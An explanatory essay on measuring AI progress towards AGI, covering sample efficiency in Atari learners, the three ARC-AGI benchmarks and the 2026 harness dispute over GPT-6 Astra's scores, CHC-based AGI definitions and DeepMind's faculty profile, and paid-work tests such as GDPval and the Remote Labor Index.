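BBF has a related difficulty within a single game. Networks like it tend to fit their early experience too closely and then learn less from what comes later. BBF therefore resets its network after every 40,000 training updates. It replaces the final layers with random weights, moves the earlier layers halfway towards random values, and relearns from a stored record of its play. This works well for two hours of Atari, but resetting a commercial language model this way every day would be impractical.

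Companies rely instead on long prompts, saved notes and retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents and gives the model the relevant passages. They also periodically retrain models on material they choose. These methods may be good enough for facts. A model that reads a note about a customer's preferences can act on it as well as one that remembers them, and people rely on notes too. Skills are harder, because much of what a practised person knows is difficult to write down. A page of advice on Frostbite would help a beginner, but it wouldn't replace practice at timing the jumps. Whether notes and retrieval can substitute for learning therefore depends on how much of a job can be put into words, and success at short tasks is weak evidence that they can.

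### Whether slow learning matters

Defenders of deep learning often reply that evolution did much of people's training in advance. Lake and colleagues agree that people never start from scratch, and say this is their point, because a machine also needs a rich starting point, wherever it comes from, to learn as quickly as a person.

An experiment described by MIT Technology Review (2018) indicates how much that starting point contributes. People who see a new game with a robot, ladders and a princess guess at once what to do. The best machine took about four million keyboard actions, or 37 hours of play. When the researchers altered the game so that prior knowledge no longer helped, the time people needed rose from about two minutes to more than twenty. Prior knowledge thus made people roughly ten times faster, but even without it they needed only about a hundredth of the machine's time.

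The evolutionary reply is weaker for language. The human genome has about three billion letters, which would fit into 750 megabytes, while 15 trillion tokens of text take up roughly 60 terabytes. Evolution may have supplied an efficient way of learning and some expectations about objects and people, but no child is born knowing English, and the genome is too small to hold anything resembling the training text.

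In 2016 Lake and colleagues doubted that ordinary training on ever larger datasets would produce such a starting point. Language models have since weakened that doubt, because a current model knows what an igloo is before it sees Frostbite. But this knowledge does not immediately produce skill. *AtariBench* (2026) tested general models that can interpret images, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 20 Atari games in runs of thirty seconds. On 16 of the games the researchers could also test programs trained for that one game, and these came first on 14. Thirty seconds leaves almost no time to practise, so the result reflects the models' first attempts more than how fast they could improve.

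Another reply is that models do learn quickly, from examples in the prompt. In 2024, Google gave its Gemini 1.5 model a grammar book, a dictionary and some example sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. Google reported that the model translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. If that result is representative, slow training can produce a fast learner, much as evolution did. That would undermine the claim that deep learning cannot lead to humanlike sample efficiency, at least for material that fits in a prompt. The objection about continual learning would remain, because the model's weights don't change and it would need the materials again in the next conversation.

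The most practical reply is that inefficient learning does no harm if a company pays for it once and copies the result millions of times. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, supports this. Lake and colleagues estimate that it learned from 100 million games or more, while Lee Sedol, the champion it defeated in 2016, had probably played about 50,000. AlphaGo's extra games required only computation, because it could play against itself. Wherever a simulator or an automatic check provides unlimited practice, a developer can ignore sample efficiency and still build a system that outperforms any person.

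Ye and colleagues say this fails in robotics and healthcare, because practice there is slow, expensive or dangerous. Copying also doesn't help with knowledge that exists only in one workplace, such as why a particular client's accounts never balance in March. A million copies of a frozen model can encounter a million such problems in a day, but no copy gets better at its own job unless someone records what it found and feeds it back. A lesson reaches the other copies only if the developer collects it and retrains the model.

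## The ARC puzzles and their use as a test of general intelligence

AlphaGo's 100 million practice games made it a better Go player than any person, but that skill reveals little about how well it could learn anything else. In 2019 François Chollet based a theory of intelligence on this difference between skill and the ability to learn. He argued that skill at a known task is weak evidence of intelligence because a developer can produce it with training data or by programming in the relevant knowledge. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills instead.

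His definition uses the mathematics of information. In simplified form:

intelligence = average over many tasks of [skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)]

- Skill is the level of performance the system reaches, weighted by the value of the task.
- Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the simplest rule fitting the training examples does not supply. It is close to zero if the test merely repeats the training.
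- Prior knowledge is the share of the solution the system had before it began to learn the task.
- Experience is the amount of relevant information it takes in while learning.

Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with a difficulty of 0.6, and both start with prior knowledge of 0.1. If the first needs experience of 0.1 and the second needs 0.5, the task contributes a value of 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.1) = 3 to the first system's average and 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.5) = 1 to the second's.

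Nobody can calculate this for a real system, because the exact quantities depend on the length of the shortest program that solves each task, which no general method can find. Chollet therefore designed puzzles that need little prior knowledge and allow little practice, so that skill at them would be a rough guide to learning efficiency. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, questions whether the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to this kind of efficiency, but says that efficiency is one sign of it. That seems fair, because the formula gives little credit for an expert's accumulated knowledge, which most people would count as part of her intelligence.

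### The first version and o3

Chollet released the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, in November 2019. It contains 1,000 puzzles made of small coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few input grids with their matching outputs, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new input. The rules draw only on basic ideas about objects, shapes, numbers and goals, much like the early abilities that Lake and colleagues thought machines lacked.

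In the first example of a simple puzzle of this type, a blue L-shape might float above a grey bar on the bottom edge of the grid, and in the output it rests on the bar. In the second, the bar runs down the left edge, and a red square has slid left to touch it. The first example fits both "move the shape down" and "move blue cells down", but the second rules these out and leaves "slide each shape straight to the grey bar". The test grid has the bar along the top and two green shapes below it, so both shapes must move up. The solver gets two attempts, and every cell must be correct.

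*H-ARC* (LeGris and Vong, 2024) tested 1,729 people on the 800 public ARC puzzles. The average score was 76.2% on the training puzzles and 64.2% on the evaluation puzzles. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) lists human performance as 100% on every version of ARC, but that is what a panel of people can solve between them, and one person typically scores much less.

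Machines were far behind humans on these puzzles for years. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), 913 teams entered the first competition in 2020, and the winner solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse, with GPT-3 scoring 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o only 5% in 2024. That year the best open-source entry in the competition reached 53.5% with test-time training, which adjusts a network's weights on each puzzle's examples before the network answers.

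In December 2024, OpenAI presented o3, a model that works through long chains of reasoning before it answers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 scored 75.7% on 100 private puzzles when it made six attempts at each one internally, and 87.5% when it made 1,024. At OpenAI's later prices, the lower score cost about $26 per puzzle and the higher score about $4,560, while ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (2024), by the programmer Simon Willison, notes that the cost of the higher score was not public at the time.

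With the larger number of attempts, o3 also solved 91.5% of the 400 public evaluation puzzles. LeGris and Vong's participants averaged 64.2% on the same puzzles, so by that comparison o3 outperformed the average person, at enormous expense. But OpenAI had trained it on three-quarters of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training.

Costs then fell quickly. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had passed 96% at $7.17 per puzzle, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 93.0% at $1.88.

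### The second version

ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025 with the same format and harder rules. A puzzle may require applying several steps in order, or interpreting a symbol whose meaning depends on its surroundings. People took about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 for the first version. More than 400 people tried the puzzles, and the average participant scored 60%.

ARC Prize found that the version of o3 OpenAI eventually released, which differed from the one tested in December, scored under 3%. Less than a year later, Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6%, at $13.62 per puzzle. Competition entrants had limited computing power, and the winning entry scored only 24% after training on hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles.

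Vahdati and colleagues find that scores fall by a factor of two to three between the first version of ARC and the second for every type of system, and they infer a fundamental weakness in combining rules. But in their own most recent figures, Gemini 3 Deep Think dropped only from 96% to 84.6%, so the weakness was either not fundamental or not shared by every type of system.

### Games without instructions

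The third version, released in March 2026, consists of small computer games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, and can press one of up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. In one game, the player has to discover that one key turns a bucket, that another dips it in paint, and that the aim is to copy a pattern in the corner. The first level is a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. Unlike Frostbite, the games are turn-based, so reflexes don't matter.

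*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the 2025 competition, says the games require abilities including exploration, planning, memory and finding a goal. It also expresses the hope that counting actions will allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and machines learn.

The foundation paid 486 members of the public to try candidate games at a centre in San Francisco. Ten people attempted each game once, and a game remained eligible only if at least two of them finished every level. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore follows from how the foundation chose them. The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, which excludes everyone who did not.

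A system's score on a level depends on how its action count compares with that baseline:

level score = (human baseline ÷ system's actions)²

The rule caps the credit for beating the baseline, gives later levels more weight, and ends an attempt once it has used five times the baseline number of actions. In this invented game, the system matches people on the first level, falls behind on the next two, and fails the fourth.

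| Level | Weight | Human baseline | System's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 120 | 6.25% | 0.19 |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | Stopped at 200 | 0% | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | Not reached | 0% | 0 |

The system finished three of the five levels, but its total score is 1.69 out of a possible 15, or about 11%. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that the scoring counts only moves, so a system can compute for any length of time between them without losing points.

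People lose points under this rule too. A person who finished every level with twice the baseline number of actions would score 25%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI benefits from a low human figure, but the scoring rule makes an average well below 100% plausible.

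The foundation keeps 55 games semi-private, giving them only to models under test. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on these games at launch, with 0.50% after the foundation rescored the results in April. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed with 0.40%, GPT-5.4 with 0.20% and Grok 4.20 with 0.10%.

### How the models failed

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recorded attempts by two slightly later models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. Most often, a model identified what a key did but not what it was for. In the bucket game, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that one key turned the container and by its sixth that another applied paint, but it never combined the two to copy the pattern.

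Models also treated new games as if they were familiar ones, such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted moves testing rules that didn't apply. Sometimes they won a level without understanding it. Opus finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while acting on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The second level required it to push objects and match shapes, but it kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

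Opus tended to fail by settling early on a false theory and acting on it. GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea, but it kept considering other games and didn't turn the idea into a plan. The diagnosis is less certain for GPT-5.5, because the official run returned no reasoning and ARC Prize had to use a separate run that prompted the model to explain itself. AI coding tools also made the first pass through the records, which a person then checked.

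### The harness dispute

Some of these failures may have come from the test software. At first ARC Prize gave every model the same short prompt and no tools, because it feared that scores with a custom harness would reflect the ingenuity of the person who built the harness. Its own trials supported this concern. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

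In July 2026 OpenAI objected to two features of the official harness. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest model, had to work out the game again each time from a list of past moves and brief notes. It also dropped the oldest part of the record once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, which summarises the earlier conversation, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

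ARC Prize doesn't accept scores on the public games as evidence of progress towards AGI, because those games are easier and developers can study them. But OpenAI compared the two settings on the same games, so the improvement is still informative. OpenAI also uses both settings in its products, so they were not special preparation for ARC.

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra both ways when it launched in September. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on the semi-private games, with total costs shown to the nearest thousand dollars:

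| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Even with its reasoning effort set to none, Astra did far better with the Adapter than at maximum effort without it. Keeping its earlier reasoning evidently mattered more than reasoning longer before each move. Using the Adapter was also cheaper, probably because the model didn't have to work out the game again every turn.

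Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% on the semi-private games with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the first score came from the Adapter and the second from the Standard harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage also made this mistaken comparison. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is about eight times Sol's score rather than about thirteen times. The best result on ARC Prize's own harness had been 0.50% in March and 30.16% in July, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, so progress was extremely fast even on the stricter measure.

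The Standard harness is the fairer way to compare models with each other, because they all play under the same conditions. The Provider Adapter is fairer for comparing models with people, because human testers remembered what they had been thinking from one move to the next. A person who forgot every thought after each move, and had only a written note to go on, would surely play much worse. ARC Prize replies that the Standard harness provides all the information a player needs and that a future AGI should be able to cope with it. That may be a reasonable requirement for an AGI, but ARC Prize didn't test people under the same restriction.

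With the Adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. ARC Prize had predicted before the launch that action counts would continue to separate people from machines, and it acknowledges that it was wrong. People are still much cheaper, since Astra's 99.9% run cost about $340 per game and testers earned about $18 for each game they finished.

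### Repaired weaknesses or learned targets

The history of the three versions supports two readings. Each version may have exposed a real weakness that developers then repaired, or developers may have targeted each version and learned to score well on it without making their systems much more intelligent.

The early history of ARC-AGI-1 supports the first reading. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in March 2026 that, despite years of growth in training data and computing, language models still did poorly on it if they answered without extended reasoning. Scores rose sharply when developers made models reason during the test. The foundation credits the same advance with making AI coding tools commercially useful, which a trick that worked only on coloured grids would not have done.

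The best evidence for the second reading also comes from the foundation. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, it presented the grids as numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is ARC's own colour code, so its training data evidently included a good deal of ARC material. A developer can go further by having a model write new puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of rounds, few puzzles in a private test would be new to it. The foundation believes that something like this happened with the first two versions, "either incidentally or intentionally". If so, developers raised their models' skill by adding training data, as Chollet had described in 2019. The colour code shows only that the model was trained on ARC material, not how much that raised its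 score.

A correct answer can also come from the wrong rule, as when Opus won a level with a false theory of how clicking worked. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) therefore checks both reasoning models' answers and whether the rules they infer match the concepts the puzzles are supposed to test. A model that had learned "move everything towards the longest line" would solve the sliding puzzle above but fail a puzzle with a longer line of another colour.

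Each new version provides a partial check, since developers haven't yet had time to prepare for it. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 68.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3. This drop suggests that high scores on the static puzzles did not reflect a general ability to learn. But the third version also introduced a severe scoring rule and a harness that erased the model's reasoning, so both the drop and the spring 2026 comparison of "humans 100%, AI below 1%" exaggerate the gap if taken at face value.

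Targeting is harder to show for Astra. The foundation designed the private games to differ from the 25 public ones, so practice on the public games should help less than it did with earlier versions. A developer could still train a model on many invented games of the same general type, and no one could tell from the score alone.

Even without such training, the result covers only part of Chollet's formula. It counts the experience Astra needed inside each game, but not the prior knowledge it gained from its training data. Human players also bring a lifetime of experience, and nobody has measured the prior knowledge of either. ARC Prize has shown that a model with very expensive training can now learn an unfamiliar game of this type in fewer moves than people need. This is a substantial change from DQN, which learned slowly, and it contradicts the view that deep learning cannot produce a fast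 learner, although the model's weights still don't change while it plays.

### What a perfect score would show

ARC Prize has consistently said that a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI. In 2024 it noted that o3 still failed some very easy puzzles. It wrote that AGI will have arrived when creating tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI "becomes simply impossible".

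ARC Prize applies the same reasoning to Astra. It accepts that Astra can build a working model of an unfamiliar environment and pursue a goal there without instructions. But the games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike much of the real world. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the release the beginning of "the AGI era", according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), while ARC Prize's co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

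ARC Prize has conflicting interests. It exists to measure a remaining gap, so it would lose much of its purpose if it declared the gap closed. It also depends on cooperation from the laboratories, and its president, Greg Kamradt, praised Astra in OpenAI's launch post as the best model the foundation had tested. It publishes both harness results, which makes it easier for outsiders to judge for themselves.

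ARC Prize is considering testing open-ended innovation and AI systems' ability to improve themselves in its next benchmarks. Most people couldn't do either on request, so such tests would depart from the original principle of "easy for humans, hard for AI". If ARC Prize abandons that principle because it can no longer find suitable puzzles, that would be evidence, by its own 2024 criterion, that AGI is close, at least for tasks that fit on a small grid.

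## Scoring AI on the abilities that human intelligence tests measure

ARC puzzles mostly test one ability, finding the rule behind an unfamiliar pattern. Psychologists assess people with a battery of short tests and report a separate score for each of several abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025), a paper by 33 researchers, applied this approach to AI. It scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%, on a scale where 100% means AGI.

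### How factor analysis finds abilities

Their scale builds on Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory. The evidence for the theory comes from correlations between test scores. People who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, but some pairs of tests correlate more strongly than others. Researchers use factor analysis to look for a few hidden quantities, or factors, that would explain this pattern.

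Suppose many people take two verbal tests (vocabulary and general facts) and two spatial tests (mental rotation and paper folding). Suppose also that the verbal tests correlate with each other at 0.7, as do the spatial tests, but each verbal test correlates with each spatial test at 0.3. If a single factor explained everything, the correlation between two tests would be the product of their loadings, which measure how strongly each test depends on the factor. The product of the two high correlations would then equal the product of two low ones that cover all four tests, because both products contain the same four loadings. But 0.7 × 0.7 is 0.49 and 0.3 × 0.3 is 0.09, so one factor is not enough.

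Two factors, one verbal and one spatial, fit these correlations. If each test has a loading of 0.84 on its factor, the two tests in each pair correlate at about 0.7 (0.84 × 0.84). For tests from different pairs to correlate at 0.3, the factors themselves must correlate at about 0.43 (0.7 × 0.43 = 0.3), which suggests a more general factor above both.

A century of such analyses produced a hierarchy with three levels. The bottom level contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as associative memory and spatial scanning. The middle level contains broad abilities, such as reasoning about new problems and processing speed, and the top level is general intelligence, or *g*. Almost all the major intelligence tests that a psychologist gives to one person at a time now follow this model. Hendrycks and colleagues call it the most empirically validated model of human intelligence. One of them, Kevin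 McGrew, helped develop it, so their judgment is not independent, but they also cite published criticism of it.

### Ten domains worth ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range and level of its cognitive abilities. They derived ten domains from the broad abilities that human intelligence tests measure and gave each a tenth of the total score. Reasoning got no extra weight because they did not assume that reasoning tests predict performance on other tests as strongly in machines as they do in people.

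| Domain | What the tests cover | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, society, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Letters, comprehension, composition, usage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, finding rules, planning, other people's beliefs | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images | 2% | 4% |
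| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information for days | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas quickly, not inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Understanding and generating images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, voice, rhythm, music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Reading, writing, reacting, comparing | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

Ten of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained came from vision and hearing, on which GPT-4 scored zero. Scores for memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not improve, and these three abilities account for 23 of the 43 points still missing.

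One of the tasks is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The examiner asks a person to sort cards but doesn't reveal the rule, says only whether each choice is right, and later changes the rule without warning. GPT-5 did not earn the one point for adaptation, which requires making fewer than 15 errors. Another task asks what strategy won Napoleon his South African campaign, and a good answer points out that he never fought there. Neither model earned the four points for not inventing facts, which require a system to answer falsely on fewer than 5% of a set of short factual questions without searching the web.

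Many of the points depend on thresholds of this kind, so a score is not a percentage of human ability. A model that cut its rate of invented answers from 40% to 6% would gain no points, while a further cut to 4% could earn all four. The definition specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, which makes it harder for developers to train for the test. But human graders have to judge many of the answers, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders may reach different totals.

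### The zero for memory storage

In one memory task, the system sees several cartoon aliens, each with a name, and has to name them after 48 hours' worth of other experience. In others it has to recall the plot of a 3,000-word story, repeat a phone number, or keep signing a user's emails in the style he asked for a week earlier. These tasks are easy within a single conversation, but the questions must come in a new session, and the rules forbid external tools such as web search. Since a released model's weights don't change during use, nothing from the first session reaches the second.

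The score of zero therefore applies to a model working without notes. A chatbot that saved the phone number to a file and read the file at the start of the next session would answer correctly. It is unclear from the rules whether a memory feature built into the product counts as an external tool.

Hendrycks and colleagues regard long prompts and document search as "capability contortions", which use a strength to hide a weakness. Long prompts are expensive, and the researchers expect them to fail for work that builds up context over days or weeks. The objection is stronger for skills than for facts such as phone numbers, which a model can look up.

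### One set of scores, several totals

Adding up the domains assumes that a strength in one can make up for a weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, rejects this assumption and replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages:

total = (average of sᵖ)^(1/p)

Here s is the score in each domain as a percentage of its maximum, and p controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. At p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which penalizes uneven scores even more. A system that scores 90% in one domain and 10% in another gets 50% with the ordinary average, 30% with the geometric mean and 18% with the harmonic mean.

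The ordinary average of GPT-5's ten scores is 57%, but their geometric mean is zero because it multiplies the scores together and one of them is zero. Fourati, who started from an earlier total of 58%, reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5 because he replaces every zero with a tiny positive number. Making that number ten times smaller lowers the result by about a fifth.

The geometric mean can also exaggerate improvement. If GPT-5's memory storage rose from 0% to 1% of the human standard, its geometric mean would rise from 0% to 39%, while its ordinary average would rise by a tenth of a point. Fourati's preferred measure averages the results for every p between −1 and 1, which gives GPT-4 7% and GPT-5 24%. He argues that 24% is more realistic because it is closer to GPT-5's scores of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2. This is weak support because ARC-AGI-2 tests one kind of reasoning. Another model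 reached 84.6% on it within months, but that score is not evidence that the model's memory had improved.

How much a missing ability matters depends on the task, so no formula can determine it. Lacking long-term memory doesn't hurt a system when it answers a single question, but it could ruin the system's work on a project that lasts months. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% and still suffer from "amnesia", and they recommend publishing the ten scores alongside the total.

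Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, say the framework suggests "we're already halfway to AGI", and that the rest will mostly take ordinary research and engineering. Adam Khoja is one of the researchers behind the definition. But "halfway" would make sense only if all the points were about equally hard to gain, and more than half of the missing ones are in domains where two years of progress had added no points. In a later note, Khoja repeated a forecast that can at least be checked, giving a 50% chance of a score of 95 or more by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

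### Google DeepMind's profile of percentiles

The framework that Burnell and colleagues published in March 2026 gives no total score. It lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Two further faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others. Speed makes up a tenth of the 2025 score, but Burnell and colleagues measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware.

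Under the protocol, evaluators first give the system private, independently checked tasks for each faculty. The tasks come in several formats because the quirks of a single format can raise or lower the scores of both people and machines. Evaluators then give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Finally, they calculate the share of the sample that the system outscores on each faculty. A system that outscores 620 of 1,000 people on memory tasks would be at the 62nd percentile for memory. Because a model can answer the same question differently each time, every percentile needs a margin of error.

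In this scheme, a system matches at least half of the sample if it scores above the median on all ten faculties. This standard is stricter than it sounds. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten (½ to the tenth power). Human abilities correlate, so the real share would be larger, but most people would still fall below the median on at least one. A system could therefore fail the standard and still be more evenly capable than a typical person.

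Burnell and colleagues scored no real system, and the three profiles they print are hypothetical. They found large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. When they announced the framework, Google launched a contest on Kaggle, its data science competition platform, to produce the missing tests. Lothian (2026), an entrant, reports in *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* that contestants could write tests for any of those four faculties or for executive functions. The contest does not appear to have produced a profile of a real system so far.

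### Whether a human test measures the same thing in a machine

Psychologists test how much a person can hold in mind by reading out a list of words and numbers and asking the person to repeat it. A language model given the same test still has the list in its prompt and can consult it while answering. GPT-4 earned full marks for working memory with text, but a person who could read the list while answering would also earn full marks.

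An AI's failures can mislead too. GPT-4 got full marks for writing but no points for tasks such as counting the letter r in "raspberry". An adult who couldn't count the letters in a word probably couldn't read. GPT-4 had trouble because it received text as tokens, which are often whole words, rather than as letters. Burnell and colleagues treat this direct intake of text as a form of perception that people don't have.

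Another problem is that factor analysis describes how people differ from one another. An ability that every healthy adult had to the same degree would not affect the correlations, so a theory derived from them could omit something that people take for granted and machines lack. The correlations also may not hold for machines. People who do well on a reasoning test usually do fairly well on a memory test, but GPT-5 earned seven points out of ten for reasoning and none for storing memories.

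Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies in which many AI capabilities rose together with the computing used in training. AI systems may therefore have a general factor of their own. It need not resemble the human one, since it could simply reflect how much a developer spent on computing.

These objections weaken the framework, but it is still useful. It tests dozens of narrow abilities, so one shortcut can't produce a high total, and it calls for evaluators to rephrase questions in case a model has memorised the answers. The memory failures are also easier to interpret than most of the successes, because an assistant that cannot recall yesterday's meeting has a practical defect, however its memory works. Weaknesses in other faculties are harder to interpret, and Burnell and colleagues admit that researchers have yet to show how each one affects real work.

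### Which people, and with which tools

The "well-educated adult" of the 2025 definition is a composite. Some thresholds come from earlier measurements of people, such as 86% on a logic test and an error rate of 5.83% in transcribing clear speech. Others are round numbers, such as 80% on each of five visual reasoning tests. Full marks for finding rules require a score in the top tenth of the population. An AI can earn points for science by getting the highest grade in an Advanced Placement exam, an American school test of college-level material. Often only about a fifth of candidates get that grade. Other points require competition algebra, multivariable calculus or generating short videos.

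Hendrycks and colleagues concede that 100% represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, not just anyone with a degree. They report no total for any actual person. If graduates averaged, for illustration, 80%, GPT-5 would have been 23 points behind the typical graduate, though it was 43 points short of 100%. So the total may overstate the gap between AI and ordinary educated people.

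Burnell and colleagues complain that earlier attempts to measure progress towards AGI, including this one and Chollet's, lack robust comparisons with people. The complaint applies to the human baselines for Atari, which relied on one professional tester, and for ARC, where 100% is what a panel can solve between them. These baselines measure different things, yet both are presented publicly as the performance of "humans". A representative sample would be much better but expensive, because hundreds of adults would have to take a long battery of tests whose questions must stay secret.

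The two teams also disagree about when a model should be allowed to use tools. Hendrycks and colleagues decide this task by task, so a model may search the web for current affairs but not for questions about common sense. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, though they admit that a history test with web access measures searching rather than memory. An employer needs to know what the whole system can do, but a researcher who wants to know what the model has learned needs the tools switched off. Publishing results with and without tools would serve both purposes, as ARC Prize did by publishing results for Astra's two harnesses.

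### No scores for the models of 2026

Nobody appears to have published a score for a 2026 model on either scale. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The nearest substitute is Todd's informal guess, in *Do we already have AGI?*, that GPT-5.4 with software for working as an agent would do better, especially on memory. He strongly doubts that it would reach 100%, and he suspects that a perfect score would not be enough for AGI, because some of the missing abilities are hard to test.

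In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. That year is almost over, and the 57% score is too old to describe the present gap. A current model might well earn the point for adaptation that GPT-5 missed, since Astra learned unfamiliar games quickly. The current model's score for memory storage would depend largely on whether the graders let it keep notes.

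## Comparing AI with people at paid work

Tests of separate abilities don't show whether a system can do the work that employers pay for. In autumn 2025, two tests of paid work appeared within weeks of each other, with very different results. OpenAI reported that the best AI systems were approaching the quality of experienced professionals. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that studies AI risks, and Scale AI, which sells training data and testing to AI developers, found that the best system could complete only 2.5% of a set of freelance projects.

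### GDPval

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, used national statistics to choose the occupations in OpenAI's test. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. In each, they picked the occupations with the largest total wages, provided that at least 60% of the work was digital. This gave them 44 occupations, including compliance officers, film editors and estate agents.

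Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and a finished product made by a human expert. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote from a price list. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average.

The published scores come from 220 of these tasks. Graders from the relevant occupation saw the request and ranked two or more unlabelled products. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, and two graders agreed 71% of the time. The graders could sometimes guess which product came from a machine. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, for example, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

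Claude Opus 4.1, made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, came first. Graders rated 47.6% of its outputs as good as the expert's or better. It was strongest on layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. The paper claims that models matched or beat the experts in "just over half the tasks", which is hard to reconcile with 47.6%. Still, OpenAI published a test that a competitor won, so it probably didn't design the test just to make its own models look good.

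### The Remote Labor Index

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought samples of past projects from freelancers on Upwork, a large online marketplace, added some from other sources, and kept 240. The projects included a set of product animations for earbuds and an arrangement of "Singin' in the Rain" for particular instruments. The average project cost $632.60 and took 28.9 hours, but a few large projects raise these averages, and the medians were $200 and 11.5 hours. Together the projects represent more than 6,000 hours of work worth about $144,000.

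An AI agent (a model that can use tools and work through many steps) receives the client's brief and files. Three evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's, and the majority decides. The project counts as automated only if the AI's work satisfies the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and "a reasonable client" would accept it. The best agent, a commercial product called Manus, met this standard on six of 240 projects (2.5%), and GPT-5 met it on 1.7%. The projects Manus completed successfully were mostly cheap, worth $1,720 in total.

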